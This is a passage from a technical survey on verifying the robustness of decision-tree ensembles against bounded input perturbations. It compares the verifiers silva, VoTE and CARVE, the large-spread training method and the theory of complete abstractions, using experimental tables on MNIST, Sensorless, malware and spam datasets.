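For the other direction, suppose that the algorithm returns "unstable" because it has found a piece with a wrong label. After the final split, all inputs in an undecided piece reach the same leaf in every tree, so the analysis calculates their scores exactly, and the label is real as long as the piece contains at least one input. The theorem needs exact comparisons to guarantee that it does. If the domain could only approximate intersections, a piece might look non-empty when no input satisfied all its conditions, and its label would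 be spurious.

The theorem concerns the set γ(a), so an exact answer about an attacker also requires γ(a) to equal the perturbation set. If γ(a) is larger, a "stable" answer is still a proof, but an "unstable" answer may refer to an input that the attacker cannot produce. This can happen, for example, when the total change the attacker can make is limited.

Boxes meet both conditions for ordinary trees and L∞ attackers, because a threshold comparison only shortens one interval of a box and the L∞ ball is a box. The tool's documentation, abstract-machine-learning's *Silva* (2019), lists the same two conditions and notes that when they are not both met, an extra label may result from lost precision.

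The intervals must be able to exclude their endpoints. If silva could use only closed intervals, it would have to represent (0.5, 0.55] as [0.5, 0.55], which adds the point 0.5. That point reaches the other leaf of both trees, so a one-pass analysis of the piece would again give a total between −2 and 6, and splitting again at 0.5 would not help.

The theorem also covers domains other than boxes. For trees that compare the sum or difference of two features with a threshold, Ranzato and Zanella suggest octagons, which describe such comparisons exactly. Every box is an octagon, so the L∞ ball still meets the second condition.

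### How the number of pieces grows

Each split can replace a piece with as many new pieces as the tree has reachable leaves. The loop usually accepts many pieces early, so it does not have to examine every combination of leaves. But the number of pieces can still grow exponentially, even for simple ensembles.

Suppose a model has 50 features, each tested by its own copy of tree A and its own copy of tree B. Each pair always sums to 2, so the model's total is always 100. If every feature has the value 0.45 and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1, a single pass gives a lower bound of −2 for each pair and −100 for the total. Splitting along one feature makes that pair's contribution exact and raises the total's lower bound by 4, so the bound becomes positive only after splits on 26 features. Each split doubles the number of pieces, so the proof needs 2²⁶ pieces, or about 67 million.

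Other methods solve this example almost immediately. Andriushchenko and Hein's algorithm for stumps groups the trees by feature and finds the exact minimum of 100. Chen and colleagues' merging finds it after one level if each copy of tree A is next to its partner. The explosion therefore comes from the splitting strategy, which treats the 50 features jointly although the pairs do not affect one another. Ranzato and Zanella suggest that future versions could use techniques from program analysis to handle combinations of paths better.

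The order of work matters more for attackable inputs than for robust ones. To show that an input is attackable, silva needs to find only one piece with a wrong label, so it begins with the pieces that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. For a robust input, it has to examine every piece, so their order makes no difference. The order of the trees can still matter, because some trees resolve more of the uncertainty than others. VoTE uses the trees in the order the model file lists them, which users can change by rearranging the file.

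### What refinement added to VoTE

In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani compared VoTE with its earlier version, which listed every combination of leaves. One task was to predict whether two moving vehicles would collide, and the attacker could change each input by 0.05. For a forest of 25 trees with depth 15, refinement reduced the time for 3,000 test cases from 1,637 seconds to 2 seconds.

In the first MNIST experiment, the attacker could alter only a 5 × 5 window of pixels, each by up to one brightness step. For a forest of 50 trees with depth 5, the running time fell from 21,041 seconds to 91. The speedup for boosted models was much smaller, between 1.1 and 3.8 times.

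VoTE then ran on the full problem, in which the attacker can change all 784 pixels. It verified a forest of 50 trees with depth 10 in about two hours and found that 31.4% of the test images were robust. It could not verify a forest of 75 trees within the seven-hour limit, even at depth 5. The difficulty varied greatly between images, and in one of the longer experiments a single image took 34% of the total time.

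### The MNIST results for silva

Ranzato and Zanella ran silva on the 10,000 MNIST test images, again with changes of up to one brightness step per pixel. They allowed one second per image, the tool's default. The table shows results for forests that average the trees' scores and were trained with the Gini index, a standard measure for choosing splits.

| Trees | Maximum depth | Accuracy (%) | Stable (%) | Total time (s) |
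|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 90.6 | 21.4 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 5 | 85.7 | 16.8 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 25 | 96.1 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| 25 | 50 | 96.0 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| 50 | 5 | 85.8 | 18.3 | 663 |
| 50 | 25 | 96.6 | 35.2 ± 1.7 | 971 |
| 50 | 50 | 96.5 | 35.3 ± 2.1 | 1,137 |

For the forests with 5 and 25 trees, silva determined whether the forest was stable on every image. The 25-tree forests with depths of 25 and 50 are almost equally accurate, but the deeper one is stable on 5.3 percentage points fewer images. Because silva left no image undecided, this gap is a real difference between the models. With an incomplete verifier, such a gap could come merely from looser bounds for the deeper forest.

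For 50 trees with depth 25, 35.2% ± 1.7 means that about 340 images had no answer after one second. The figure for depth 50 falls within the same range, so these results do not show which forest is more stable. A forest of 50 trees with depth 25 that chose its splits by entropy instead of the Gini index was stable on 43.1% ± 1.5 of the images. This range does not overlap with the first, so the results do support a comparison between the two training methods.

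Without the one-second limit, the slowest tenth of the images accounted for almost all of the running time on a forest of 50 trees with depth 10. These images averaged 4.36 seconds each, compared with 0.44 seconds across all images, and the slowest took 42 seconds.

### Comparing the two tools

Ranzato and Zanella also compared silva with VoTE. They used separately trained models with the same settings, so the two tools did not verify identical ensembles.

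| Model | Trees | Depth | silva: robust (%) | silva: time (s) | VoTE: robust (%) | VoTE: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 25 | 5 | 16.3 | 4 | 13.6 | 8 |
| Forest | 25 | 10 | 24.2 | 20 | 25.7 | 11 |
| Forest | 50 | 5 | 17.8 | 576 | 14.2 | 833 |
| Forest | 50 | 10 | 30.2 | 4,353 | 31.4 | 7,704 |
| Forest | 75 | 5 | 19.8 ± 0.4 | 8,289 | – | Over 7 hours |
| Boosted | 50 | 10 | 94.0 | 1 | 92.4 | 5 |
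| Boosted | 100 | 10 | 93.0 | 147 | 91.9 | 974 |
| Boosted | 150 | 10 | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 9,459 | – | Over 7 hours |

Two complete verifiers should agree on the same model, but here the shares of robust images differ by up to 3.6 percentage points. Ranzato and Zanella could not explain the gap and thought that explaining it would require a close look at VoTE's source code. The models themselves are a more likely cause. In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani converted silva's models to VoTE's format, checked that the conversion had not changed them, and ran both tools with a limit of 60 seconds per image. Both tools solved every image for six of the ten models and reported the same number of robust images for each of the six.

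The rerun also changed the ranking for speed. The table shows some of the results on a single processor core.

| Model | Trees | Depth | silva: time (s) | VoTE: time (s) | silva: memory (MB) | VoTE: memory (MB) | silva: unsolved | VoTE: unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 25 | 10 | 51 | 21 | 4,479 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Forest | 50 | 10 | 6,664 | 4,101 | 51,344 | 127 | 33 | 20 |
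| Forest | 75 | 5 | 9,710 | 7,860 | 51,328 | 68 | 91 | 84 |
| Boosted | 50 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 81 | 141 | 0 | 0 |
| Boosted | 100 | 10 | 136 | 83 | 9,591 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Boosted | 150 | 10 | 7,745 | 6,795 | 34,589 | 231 | 73 | 68 |

VoTE was at least as fast as silva on every model. In the earlier comparison, VoTE had not finished the two largest models within seven hours, whereas silva had produced an estimate. But that comparison let silva stop work on an image after 60 seconds and gave VoTE only an overall time limit. When both had the same limit, VoTE finished these models sooner and left fewer images unsolved.

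The difference in memory was much larger. On the forest of 75 trees, silva used 51 gigabytes, about 755 times as much as VoTE's 68 megabytes. This is probably because silva's search stores many unexplored pieces so that it can pick the most promising one next, whereas VoTE finishes one branch before starting another. Low memory use also makes it practical to verify many images at once. With 32 cores, VoTE's time for this forest fell from 7,860 to 296 seconds, while its memory use rose to only 104 megabytes. However, it left 11 more images unsolved than before, which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani attribute to interference between the cores.

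The papers report very different results for VoTE on boosted models with 50 trees of depth 10, and the discrepancy remains unexplained. In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani reported that VoTE took 23,292 seconds and found 16.0% of the images robust. In silva's comparison, VoTE took 5 seconds and found 92.4% robust, although the models' accuracies were almost the same, at 95.7% and 95.3%. The gap is far too large to come from different computers, and it suggests that details of training can matter more than the number or depth of the trees.

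### Sensorless: a harder test

Ranzato and Zanella also tested silva on Sensorless, a dataset with 11 classes in which each input consists of 48 measurements of the electric current in a motor drive. They scaled the features to between 0 and 1 and let the attacker change each by up to 0.01. The table shows results for 10,000 test inputs.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Accuracy (%) | Stable (%) | Total time (s) | Longest for one input (s) |
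|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 35 | 15 | 99.9 | 23.9 | 1,517 | 68 |
| Forest | 35 | 20 | 99.9 | 21.4 | 1,459 | 68 |
| Boosted | 25 | 6 | 98.8 | 22.8 | 836 | 13 |
| Boosted | 25 | 7 | 98.9 | 14.8 | 8,203 | 1,355 |
| Boosted | 30 | 6 | 98.9 | 20.2 | 6,186 | 94 |
| Boosted | 30 | 7 | 99.1 | 13.8 | 24,699 | 828 |

Verifying the boosted model with 30 trees of depth 7 took 24,699 seconds, or almost seven hours. Small changes in model size had large effects on verification time. At depth 7, a boosted model with 20 trees took 108 seconds to verify, and one with 25 trees took 8,203 seconds. Reducing the depth from 7 to 6 at 25 trees made verification about ten times faster.

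The forests were faster to verify than the largest boosted models, although the forests had more and deeper trees. Ranzato and Zanella suggest that this is because the boosted models were trained with CatBoost, which uses the same comparison at every node on a given level of a tree. Its trees are complete, so a tree of depth 7 has 128 leaves, and the attacker can reach more of them than in an ordinary tree.

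Here too, a few inputs were much harder than the rest. For the slowest model, silva verified 99.05% of the inputs in less than 30 seconds each, and 0.26% took more than five minutes.

### Complete abstractions in general

Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari (2000) showed that, under fairly general conditions, one can make an incomplete abstraction complete by adding just enough new descriptions to its domain or removing just enough existing ones. Refinement in silva resembles adding descriptions. It adds new boxes only where the analysis is inconclusive, and a collection of boxes can separate inputs that a single box would lump together.

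The theory also explains where a single pass loses precision. Let ρ(S) be the smallest set that contains S and that the domain can describe. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, define a domain as locally complete for a function f on a set S if

ρ(f(ρ(S))) = ρ(f(S)).

This means that replacing S with its description before applying f does not make the description of the result any less precise. The condition fails, for example, when S contains only the points 0.4 and 0.6, and f returns 1 between 0.45 and 0.55 and 0 elsewhere. f returns 0 at both points, so the right-hand side is [0, 0]. But the smallest interval that contains S is [0.4, 0.6], on which f also returns 1, so the left-hand side is [0, 1].

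If the domain can describe S exactly, then ρ(S) = S and the equation holds for every function. An L∞ ball is a box, so the interval domain describes it exactly. The best possible interval analysis of trees A and B on [0.35, 0.55] would therefore return [2, 2]. A single pass returns a wider interval only because it computes each tree's range separately and then adds the ranges.

Trees A and B together compute the same function as a single leaf with value 2. A single pass of the analysis is exact for the leaf but not for the two trees, so an analysis's precision can depend on how a program is written as well as on what it computes.

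For programs in general, completeness is rare and hard to recognise. Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, in *Analyzing Program Analyses*, introduced the completeness class of an abstraction, the set of all programs for which it is complete. Carpenter and Giacobazzi study the corresponding class for a single set of inputs. They prove that if the domain cannot describe this set exactly, no algorithm can decide which programs belong to the class, or even list all its members and nothing else, except in the trivial case of a domain that describes every set as "anything is possible". An algorithm can, however, list enough members to include at least one program for every function that members of the class compute.

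This problem does not arise for tree ensembles, because a verifier does not have to identify which models allow an exact analysis. Theorem 4.5 covers every ensemble with ordinary threshold splits, provided that the domain describes the perturbation set exactly.

That second condition is essential. In their proof, Carpenter and Giacobazzi take a point that the description includes but the original set does not, and construct a program that produces an output only at that point. The same idea works with trees. If a perturbation set includes its boundary but is not a box, the smallest box around it contains some point outside the set. A single tree can assign one label to a small leaf box around this point and another label everywhere else. The tree is stable on the perturbation set, but silva, which starts from the larger box, would report it as unstable.

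## The case for training ensembles that are easy to verify

Exact solvers, improving bounds and refinement all start from a trained ensemble, and some ensembles take too long to verify with any of them. Calzavara and colleagues propose training only ensembles that are quick to verify exactly, an approach they call verifiable learning. This shifts the difficulty from verification, which a user may repeat for thousands of inputs, to training, which usually happens once.

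### Keeping thresholds apart

Verification is hard when trees share features, because the change that misleads one tree may rule out the change that misleads another. Calzavara and colleagues prevent such conflicts by restricting the thresholds. An ensemble is large-spread for an attacker of strength ε if

|v − v′| > 2ε

whenever two different trees compare the same feature with the thresholds v and v′. Thresholds within a single tree can be any distance apart.

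The factor of 2 arises because the attacker can move a feature with value x anywhere between x − ε and x + ε, an interval of length 2ε. If thresholds from different trees are more than 2ε apart, this interval contains thresholds from at most one tree. Each feature can therefore affect at most one tree's output, so the attacker can choose the worst change for each tree without affecting the others.

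Trees A and B from the earlier examples do not meet the condition. Both have the threshold 0.5, so the distance between their thresholds is 0, but the condition requires a distance of more than 0.2 for an attacker with ε = 0.1. As a result, no single input brings both trees to their minimum of −1.

Now suppose tree B's threshold is 0.75. The distance is then 0.25, so the condition holds. On the perturbation set [0.35, 0.55], tree B always returns −1 and tree A returns 3 or −1. The lowest total is −2, which the attacker reaches at x = 0.55. A one-pass analysis computes a lower bound of −2 for both pairs of trees. This bound causes a false alarm for the original pair but corresponds to a real attack on the new one.

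The same reasoning applies to any large-spread ensemble with two classes and one number per leaf. Against an L∞ attacker, the sum of the trees' minimum outputs is the ensemble's minimum output, because a single altered input can minimize every tree at once. A one-pass analysis over boxes is therefore exact without refinement, and if it fails to prove robustness, a successful attack exists.

The condition also excludes the ensembles in Kantchelian and colleagues' proof of NP-completeness, where many trees compare the same feature with 0.5.

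### Verifying a majority vote

Calzavara and colleagues' verifier, CARVE, handles forests in which an odd number m of trees each vote for one of two classes. Besides L∞ attackers, it covers attackers limited by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) or the L0 norm (the number of features changed). CARVE verifies a correctly classified input in three steps.

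1. For each tree, find the cost of the smallest change that leads to a leaf with the wrong label. The cost is 0 if the tree is already wrong.
2. Count the trees with a cost of at most ε. If there are fewer than (m + 1)/2, they cannot form a majority, and the input is robust.
3. Otherwise, combine the (m + 1)/2 lowest costs. The attacker succeeds exactly when the combined cost is at most ε.

The changes affect different features, so their sizes are easy to combine. The combined size is the largest individual size for L∞, the sum for L1 and L0, and the square root of the sum of squares for L2. Suppose that ε = 0.1 and that, to mislead each of five trees, an attacker must change one feature by at least 0.03, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.2 respectively. The attacker has to mislead three of the five trees. Under L∞ the three smallest changes combine to 0.08, so the attack succeeds. Under L1 they combine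 to 0.17 and under L2 to about 0.104, so the input is robust against both attackers.

Calzavara and colleagues prove that if the forest is large-spread for the attacker, the algorithm returns "robust" exactly when the forest is robust on the input. The theorem covers L0, L∞ and Lp for every positive whole number p. In one direction, the smallest changes that mislead individual trees combine into a real attack on the forest, because a change that crosses a threshold in one tree crosses none in the others. In the other direction, any attack on the forest splits into separate attacks on the trees it misleads, each at least as large as the smallest attack on that tree.

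The running time is on the order of N + m log m, where N is the total number of nodes and the m log m term comes from sorting the costs. CARVE finds the costs in linear time by extending Chen and colleagues' single-tree method from L∞ to the other norms. For L1, for example, it keeps a running total on the way down the tree and, at each split, replaces the tested feature's old contribution with the new one.

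An L0 attacker can change a feature by any amount, so no distance between thresholds is large enough. Under the formal definition, a forest is then large-spread only if no two trees share a feature.

### Training a large-spread forest

One way to get a large-spread forest would be to train many trees and keep a compatible subset. Calzavara and colleagues prove that finding such a subset of a given size is NP-hard. The approach also failed in their tests on ordinary forests because any two trees violated the large-spread condition. The trees reused the same important features, often with identical thresholds.

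Their training algorithm, LSE, therefore moves thresholds as well as selecting trees. It trains two to six times as many trees as the forest needs and starts the forest with a random one. It repeatedly picks the tree that conflicts with those already chosen on the fewest features. If two thresholds are too close, LSE lowers the smaller one and raises the larger one by a random amount, between 0.5ε and 1.5ε in the experiments. These moves can create new conflicts, so LSE repeats the process for up to 100 or 500 rounds and discards the new tree if any conflict remains. Training fails if LSE runs out of trees before the forest is complete.

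LSE can make failure less likely by dividing the features into groups and training part of the forest on each group. Trees from different groups cannot conflict, but each tree can use only some of the features.

Training took at most 145 seconds for forests of 75 trees with depth 6. With 101 trees, it took 1,835 seconds in the slowest case, because each new tree's thresholds have to fit around all those already in use.

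### Results for voting forests

Calzavara and colleagues tested the method on four two-class tasks: telling T-shirts from dresses in Fashion-MNIST, telling 2s from 6s in MNIST, detecting malware (REWEMA) and detecting web spam. They used silva, with a limit of one second per input, to verify ordinary forests of the same size. The table shows results as percentages of the test inputs, for 101 trees of depth 6 and an L∞ attacker.

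| Dataset | ε | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: large-spread | Robust: ordinary | Robust: large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 96 | 96 | 91 | 93 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 96 | 92 | 51 ± 1 | 89 |
| MNIST | 0.005 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 97 |
| MNIST | 0.015 | 99 | 99 | 67 ± 5 | 94 |
| REWEMA | 0.005 | 98 | 89 | 88 | 89 |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 98 | 88 | 78 | 88 |
| Web spam | 0.0002 | 94 | 91 | 88 | 90 |
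| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94 | 85 | 81 | 82 |

On MNIST the restriction does not reduce accuracy, and at ε = 0.015 it raises the share of robust images by at least 22 percentage points. On REWEMA, however, it raises the error rate from 2% to 11% or 12%, which is a serious drawback for a malware detector. An ordinary forest with only 25 trees of depth 4 was also 88% accurate on REWEMA, so the restriction cancels out nearly all the benefit of the larger forest. On web spam, at the larger ε, the restriction improves robustness by only one point while lowering accuracy by nine.

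LSE does not train against attacks, so the gains in robustness are a side effect. Calzavara and colleagues attribute them to the distance between thresholds, which makes it harder to cause errors in several trees at once. The choice of features also matters. On REWEMA, the large-spread forests relied more on features with a few widely separated values, where a small change rarely crosses a threshold.

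CARVE can verify the same forests against other attackers. For a forest of 25 trees of depth 4 on MNIST, with ε = 0.015, it found 83% of the images robust under L∞, 88% under L2 and 93% under L1.

The speed comparison used the MNIST task with 101 trees and ε = 0.015. CARVE verified all 4,200 or so test images in 129 seconds with 0.03 gigabytes of memory. On the ordinary forest, with limits of 60 seconds and 64 gigabytes per image, silva took 14,448 seconds and left 190 images undecided. Raising the time limit to three minutes reduced that to 166, and extending it to ten minutes did not help. Memory also limited silva. With ten minutes per image, it failed on 342 images when it had 4 gigabytes and on 168 when it had 100.

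The two tools verified different forests, so these figures reflect differences in the forests as well as the verifiers. On the large-spread forest, silva should prove that every robust image is robust in its first pass, although it would still have to split the perturbation set to find counterexamples. Much of CARVE's advantage therefore probably comes from the forest it verified.

### Boosted ensembles

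In a majority vote, every tree counts equally, so an attacker targets the trees that can be misled with the smallest changes to the input. Boosted ensembles add up scores of different sizes, which makes the choice harder. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, give an example in which an input from the negative class reaches a leaf with the score 0.2. Raising one feature by 1 leads to a leaf with 0.3, and raising another by 5 leads to a leaf with 0.8. The second change is five times as large but adds six times as much to the score. Which change is better for the attacker depends on the other trees.

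An L∞ attacker can change one feature without reducing how much it can change the others. For large-spread ensembles, the verifier can therefore add up each tree's worst reachable leaf, as a one-pass analysis does, and get an exact answer in time proportional to the number of nodes.

For L0, L1, L2 and the other Lp norms, the changes to all features share one budget, and verification remains NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. The proof reduces the subset-sum problem to verification. To test whether some of the numbers 4, 6 and 9 add up to 13, the reduction uses one stump for each number s, on its own feature, that adds s to the score if the feature exceeds s and 0 otherwise. Every feature starts at 0.25, the attacker has an L1 budget of 13, and the prediction changes if the score reaches 13. Triggering the stumps for 4 and 9 takes a total change of just over 12.5 and gives a score of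 exactly 13, so the attack succeeds. If the budget and the required score are both 12, no attack works, because the stumps for 4 and 6 give a score of only 10, and every combination that scores at least 12 needs a total change of more than 12.

The stumps in this proof share no features, so the difficulty comes entirely from the shared budget. The large-spread condition does not remove it.

Calzavara and colleagues handle these cases with dynamic programming, as in the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. For an L0 attacker, let M(i, q) be the largest gain from the first i trees with at most q changed features. Then M(i, q) is the larger of

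- M(i − 1, q), which leaves tree i alone, and
- the maximum of M(i − 1, q − c) + g over the leaves of tree i, where c ≤ q is the cost of reaching the leaf and g is its gain.

For m trees of depth D and k changed features, this takes time on the order of m × k × 2ᴰ, which is practical because k is usually small.

For L1 and L2, the costs are fractions, so the verifier first multiplies them by a power of ten to get whole numbers. Every extra decimal place makes the calculation ten times longer. To save time, the verifier can round costs down and the budget up, which keeps it sound but can cause false alarms. For example, if an L1 attack needs two changes of 0.0504 each, a budget of 0.1 is too small. But the costs add up to exactly 0.1 when rounded down to three decimal places, so the verifier wrongly reports that the attack fits the budget.

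Training is simpler for boosted ensembles than for forests. Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a widely used boosting library, so that later trees cannot use a threshold too close to one that an earlier tree used for the same feature. Each new tree can then correct errors that the restriction caused earlier, and no threshold has to move after training. However, the available thresholds gradually run out, which can end training early.

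In the final version of *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues compared these models with ordinary boosted ensembles. They verified the ordinary models with silva for L∞ and with MILP for the other norms, allowing ten seconds per input. The table shows the results, in percent, for the strongest attacker of each type.

| Dataset | Attacker | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: large-spread | Robust: ordinary | Robust: large-spread |
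|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞, 0.015 | 97 | 97 | 68 ± 21 | 88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L0, 3 features | 97 | 96 | 86 | 85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 97 | 96 | 72 | 66 |
| MNIST | L∞, 0.03 | 99 | 99 | 85 ± 10 | 97 |
| MNIST | L0, 3 features | 99 | 99 | 44 ± 21 | 96 |
| MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 99 | 99 | 84 ± 4 | 84 |
| Web spam | L∞, 0.0008 | 99 | 99 | 79 ± 18 | 96 |
| Web spam | L0, 3 features | 99 | 96 | No estimate | 79 |
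| Web spam | L1, 0.004 | 99 | 96 | No estimate | 89 |

The large-spread models lose no accuracy under L∞ and at most three points under the other norms. The evidence on robustness is mixed. For MNIST with three changed features, the large-spread model is certainly more robust, because the ordinary model is robust on at most 65% of the images. For web spam under L∞, the ordinary model could be robust on up to 97% of the inputs, so the large-spread model may be no better. On Fashion-MNIST under L1 it is less robust, which Calzavara and colleagues attribute to its smaller size.

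Calzavara and colleagues also timed the verifiers on 500 inputs, using ordinary and large-spread models of the same size. On Fashion-MNIST with ε = 0.015, silva took 3,448 seconds and the new verifier, CARVE-GBM, took 4. For L0 attacks on web spam, MILP took 902 seconds and CARVE-GBM took 2. On MNIST under L∞, however, silva took 1 to 4 seconds and was at least as fast as CARVE-GBM. They could not explain this beyond noting that some instances of an NP-hard problem are easy.

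### What the restriction costs

The most obvious objection is the loss of accuracy. In the 2023 paper, Calzavara and colleagues reply that their forests are still far more accurate than always guessing the larger class, but few users would accept a malware detector on that basis. Results with boosting answer the objection better. On web spam with ε = 0.0006 and 101 trees, switching from voting to boosting raised the accuracy of large-spread models from 85% to 97% and the share of robust inputs from 82% to 96%. But the boosting experiments did not include REWEMA, the malware dataset on which the forests had lost the most accuracy.

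A second objection is that the user must choose the attacker before training. A model trained for one ε can also be verified exactly for any smaller ε, but not for a larger one. Calzavara and colleagues treat the attacker's strength as part of the problem statement and suggest that realistic perturbations may be small.

A larger perturbation ε leaves room for fewer thresholds, so fewer trees can use the same feature. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can use it when ε = 0.015, and at most two can when ε = 0.3, the value that Andriushchenko and Hein used for the digits 2 and 6.

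A different type of attacker can also require retraining. Calzavara and colleagues trained separate models for three security properties on two Twitter spam datasets. One property limits how much the score can change when a spammer sets a single easily altered feature to any value. Every test input satisfied all three properties, accuracy fell by at most two points, and checking a property on 63,401 web addresses took at most 12 seconds.

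Verifiable learning also offers little to someone who already has a model in use. CARVE assumes that the forest is large-spread, and on an ordinary forest it can even certify an attackable input. Suppose that three voting trees all test x ≤ 0.5, the input is x = 0.42 and the L1 budget is 0.1. Making one tree misclassify the input takes a change of about 0.08, so CARVE would calculate 0.16 for two trees, which is above the budget, and certify the input as robust. But a single change of just over 0.08 makes all three trees misclassify it. A user can rule out this error by comparing the thresholds before running CARVE. If the model fails that check, its owner has to retrain it or use a general verifier.

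## Attackers and models that boxes do not describe exactly

Boxes cannot exactly describe an attacker with a limit on total change, a tree that compares sums of features, or the rotated versions of an image. In these cases, a verifier that splits boxes can produce false alarms however long it runs. For ordinary ensembles, refinement with boxes gives exact answers only when the attacker's perturbation set is itself a box, as with L∞. CARVE gives exact answers for L1 and L2 attackers, but only on models trained in a special form.

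### A round ball in a square box

If an attacker can move the input (0, 0) by an L2 distance of at most 1, the perturbation set is a disc, and the smallest box around it is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. A tree assigns −1 if both features exceed 0.8 and +1 otherwise. The point (0.9, 0.9) lies in the square and is labelled −1. But the nearest corner of the −1 leaf, (0.8, 0.8), is √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13 from the input, so the attacker cannot reach the leaf and the input is robust.

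Given the square, silva would split it along the tree and report the piece where both features lie between 0.8 and 1 as a set of counterexamples. Further splitting would not help, because the model labels every point in that piece −1. The error comes from using the square to describe the attacker.

The box fits worse as the number of features grows. With d features, its corners are √d times as far from the input as an L2 attacker can go, which is 28 times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. In L1 distance, the corners for MNIST are 784 times as far as an L1 attacker can go.

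Attackers limited by L0 are an intermediate case. If the attacker can set any one pixel to any value, the perturbation set is a union of 784 boxes, one per pixel, and a box-based verifier can get an exact answer by checking each box. With three pixels there are about 80 million boxes, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

### Measuring the distance to each piece

The verifier can remove the false alarm by measuring the distance from the input to each piece, as Chen and colleagues do for the leaf boxes of a single tree. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same point of a piece is nearest to the input under every Lp norm, and that computing the distance takes time proportional to the number of features. In the example, the nearest point of the harmful piece is (0.8, 0.8), which is more than 1 away from the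 input, so the verifier can discard the piece.

This makes refinement complete again. After the last split, each piece is either entirely harmless or entirely harmful, and its distance determines whether the attacker can reach it. Before reporting a harmful piece, silva would have to measure that distance and continue the search if the piece is too far away. It could also measure distances earlier and drop pieces that are too far away before splitting them further.

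Wang and colleagues' formula treats the boundary as part of the leaf, even though a leaf for x₁ > 0.8 does not contain 0.8. For L1 and L2, this matters only when the distance exactly equals the attacker's limit. It matters more for L0, because one feature must change to move an input with x₁ = 0.8 into the leaf, but the formula counts zero changes. These errors can cause false alarms but not false proofs of robustness.

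Chen and colleagues' graph method also needs a change, because it checks boxes in pairs. Suppose one tree has a leaf for x₁ > 0.8 and another has a leaf for x₂ > 0.8. Each leaf overlaps the disc, and the leaves overlap each other, but no point lies in both leaves and the disc. Wang and colleagues therefore intersect the leaf boxes first, which gives another box, and then measure the distance to that box.

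### What a shared budget does to the difficulty

The distance check restores completeness but not speed. Wang and colleagues compare how hard exact verification is for different models and attackers. In the table, T is the number of stumps and d is the number of features.

| Model | L∞ | L0 | L1, L2 and other finite norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Linear time | Linear time | Linear time |
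| Ensemble of stumps | Polynomial time | Order of T + d log d | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For stumps under L0, the verifier computes how much the attacker can lower the total by changing each feature alone. If the largest reductions are 5, 3 and 2 and the attacker can change two features, the attacker can lower the total by at most 8. Under L1 or L2, changes also use different amounts of the attacker's budget. An L2 budget of 5, for example, allows one feature to move by 3 and another by 4, because 3² + 4² = 5². Choosing the most damaging combination is then the knapsack problem, as it was for large-spread boosted ensembles.

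For stumps under L1, Wang and colleagues divide the budget into small steps and compute a lower bound on the total by dynamic programming, much as CARVE-GBM does. To keep the bound sound despite rounding, they in effect let every feature move by up to one step without using any of the budget. The bound loses precision only if that extra movement takes some feature across a threshold.

They tested it on five two-class tasks, with ensembles of 20 stumps. The upper bound on the error rate under attack was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact value from MILP, and computing it was 40 to 120 times faster. For ensembles of 20 trees, the extended graph method matched MILP on four tasks, gave 8.8% instead of 8.6% on the fifth, and was two to eight times faster. These models are small enough that MILP verified each input in about a tenth of a second or less, so the results are weak evidence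 about ensembles with hundreds of trees.

The exact L0 results show that the choice of attacker can matter more than the precision of the verifier. All the stump ensembles were trained to resist L∞ attacks, but when an attacker could set a single feature to any value, the error rate was 4.5% for the digits 1 and 5, 26.4% for the digits 2 and 6, 95.6% for breast cancer and 100% for diabetes.

### Splits that combine features

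Boxes can also be inexact because of the model. Suppose trees A and B, whose outputs always sum to 2, use the test x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 instead of x ≤ 0.5. The input is (0.45, 0.45) and an L∞ attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1, so the perturbation set is a square, which a box describes exactly.

The line x₁ + x₂ = 1 cuts off one corner of this square. The smallest box around the remaining part is the original square, so splitting along tree A does not shrink the box on that side. Both leaves of each tree still appear reachable, and the range for the total stays at −2 to 6. After using both trees, silva would wrongly report the ensemble as unstable. Cutting the square into smaller squares would not help either, because the line would always pass through some of them.

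Octagons, which Ranzato and Zanella suggest for such trees, avoid this problem. An octagon can record x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 for one piece and x₁ + x₂ > 1 for the other, if the implementation supports strict inequalities. Each tree then has one reachable leaf on each piece, and the total is 2 on both. For tests that sum more than two features, they suggest octahedra, which can bound sums and differences of any number of features. Tests with arbitrary weights, such as 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ ≤ k, require polyhedra, which allow any linear inequality.

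The added precision requires much more computation. A box for an MNIST image has 1,568 bounds, two per pixel, whereas an octagon can have about 1.2 million more for the pairs of pixels. Ranzato and Zanella implemented only boxes in silva, so they did not test the other domains on trees. Researchers have had little reason to do so, since widely used ensembles rarely contain multi-feature splits.

Richer domains could also describe some attackers better. With two features, an L1 ball is a diamond, which an octagon describes exactly. With d features, it is an octahedron, but describing it takes 2ᵈ inequalities. An L2 ball is curved, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly, and the distance check is more practical.

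### Rotated and rescaled images

*Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023) uses VoTE to check tree ensembles against changes in how an object appears to a camera. The method combines a rotation, a change of scale or a shift with a change in lighting, and encloses the results in a box.

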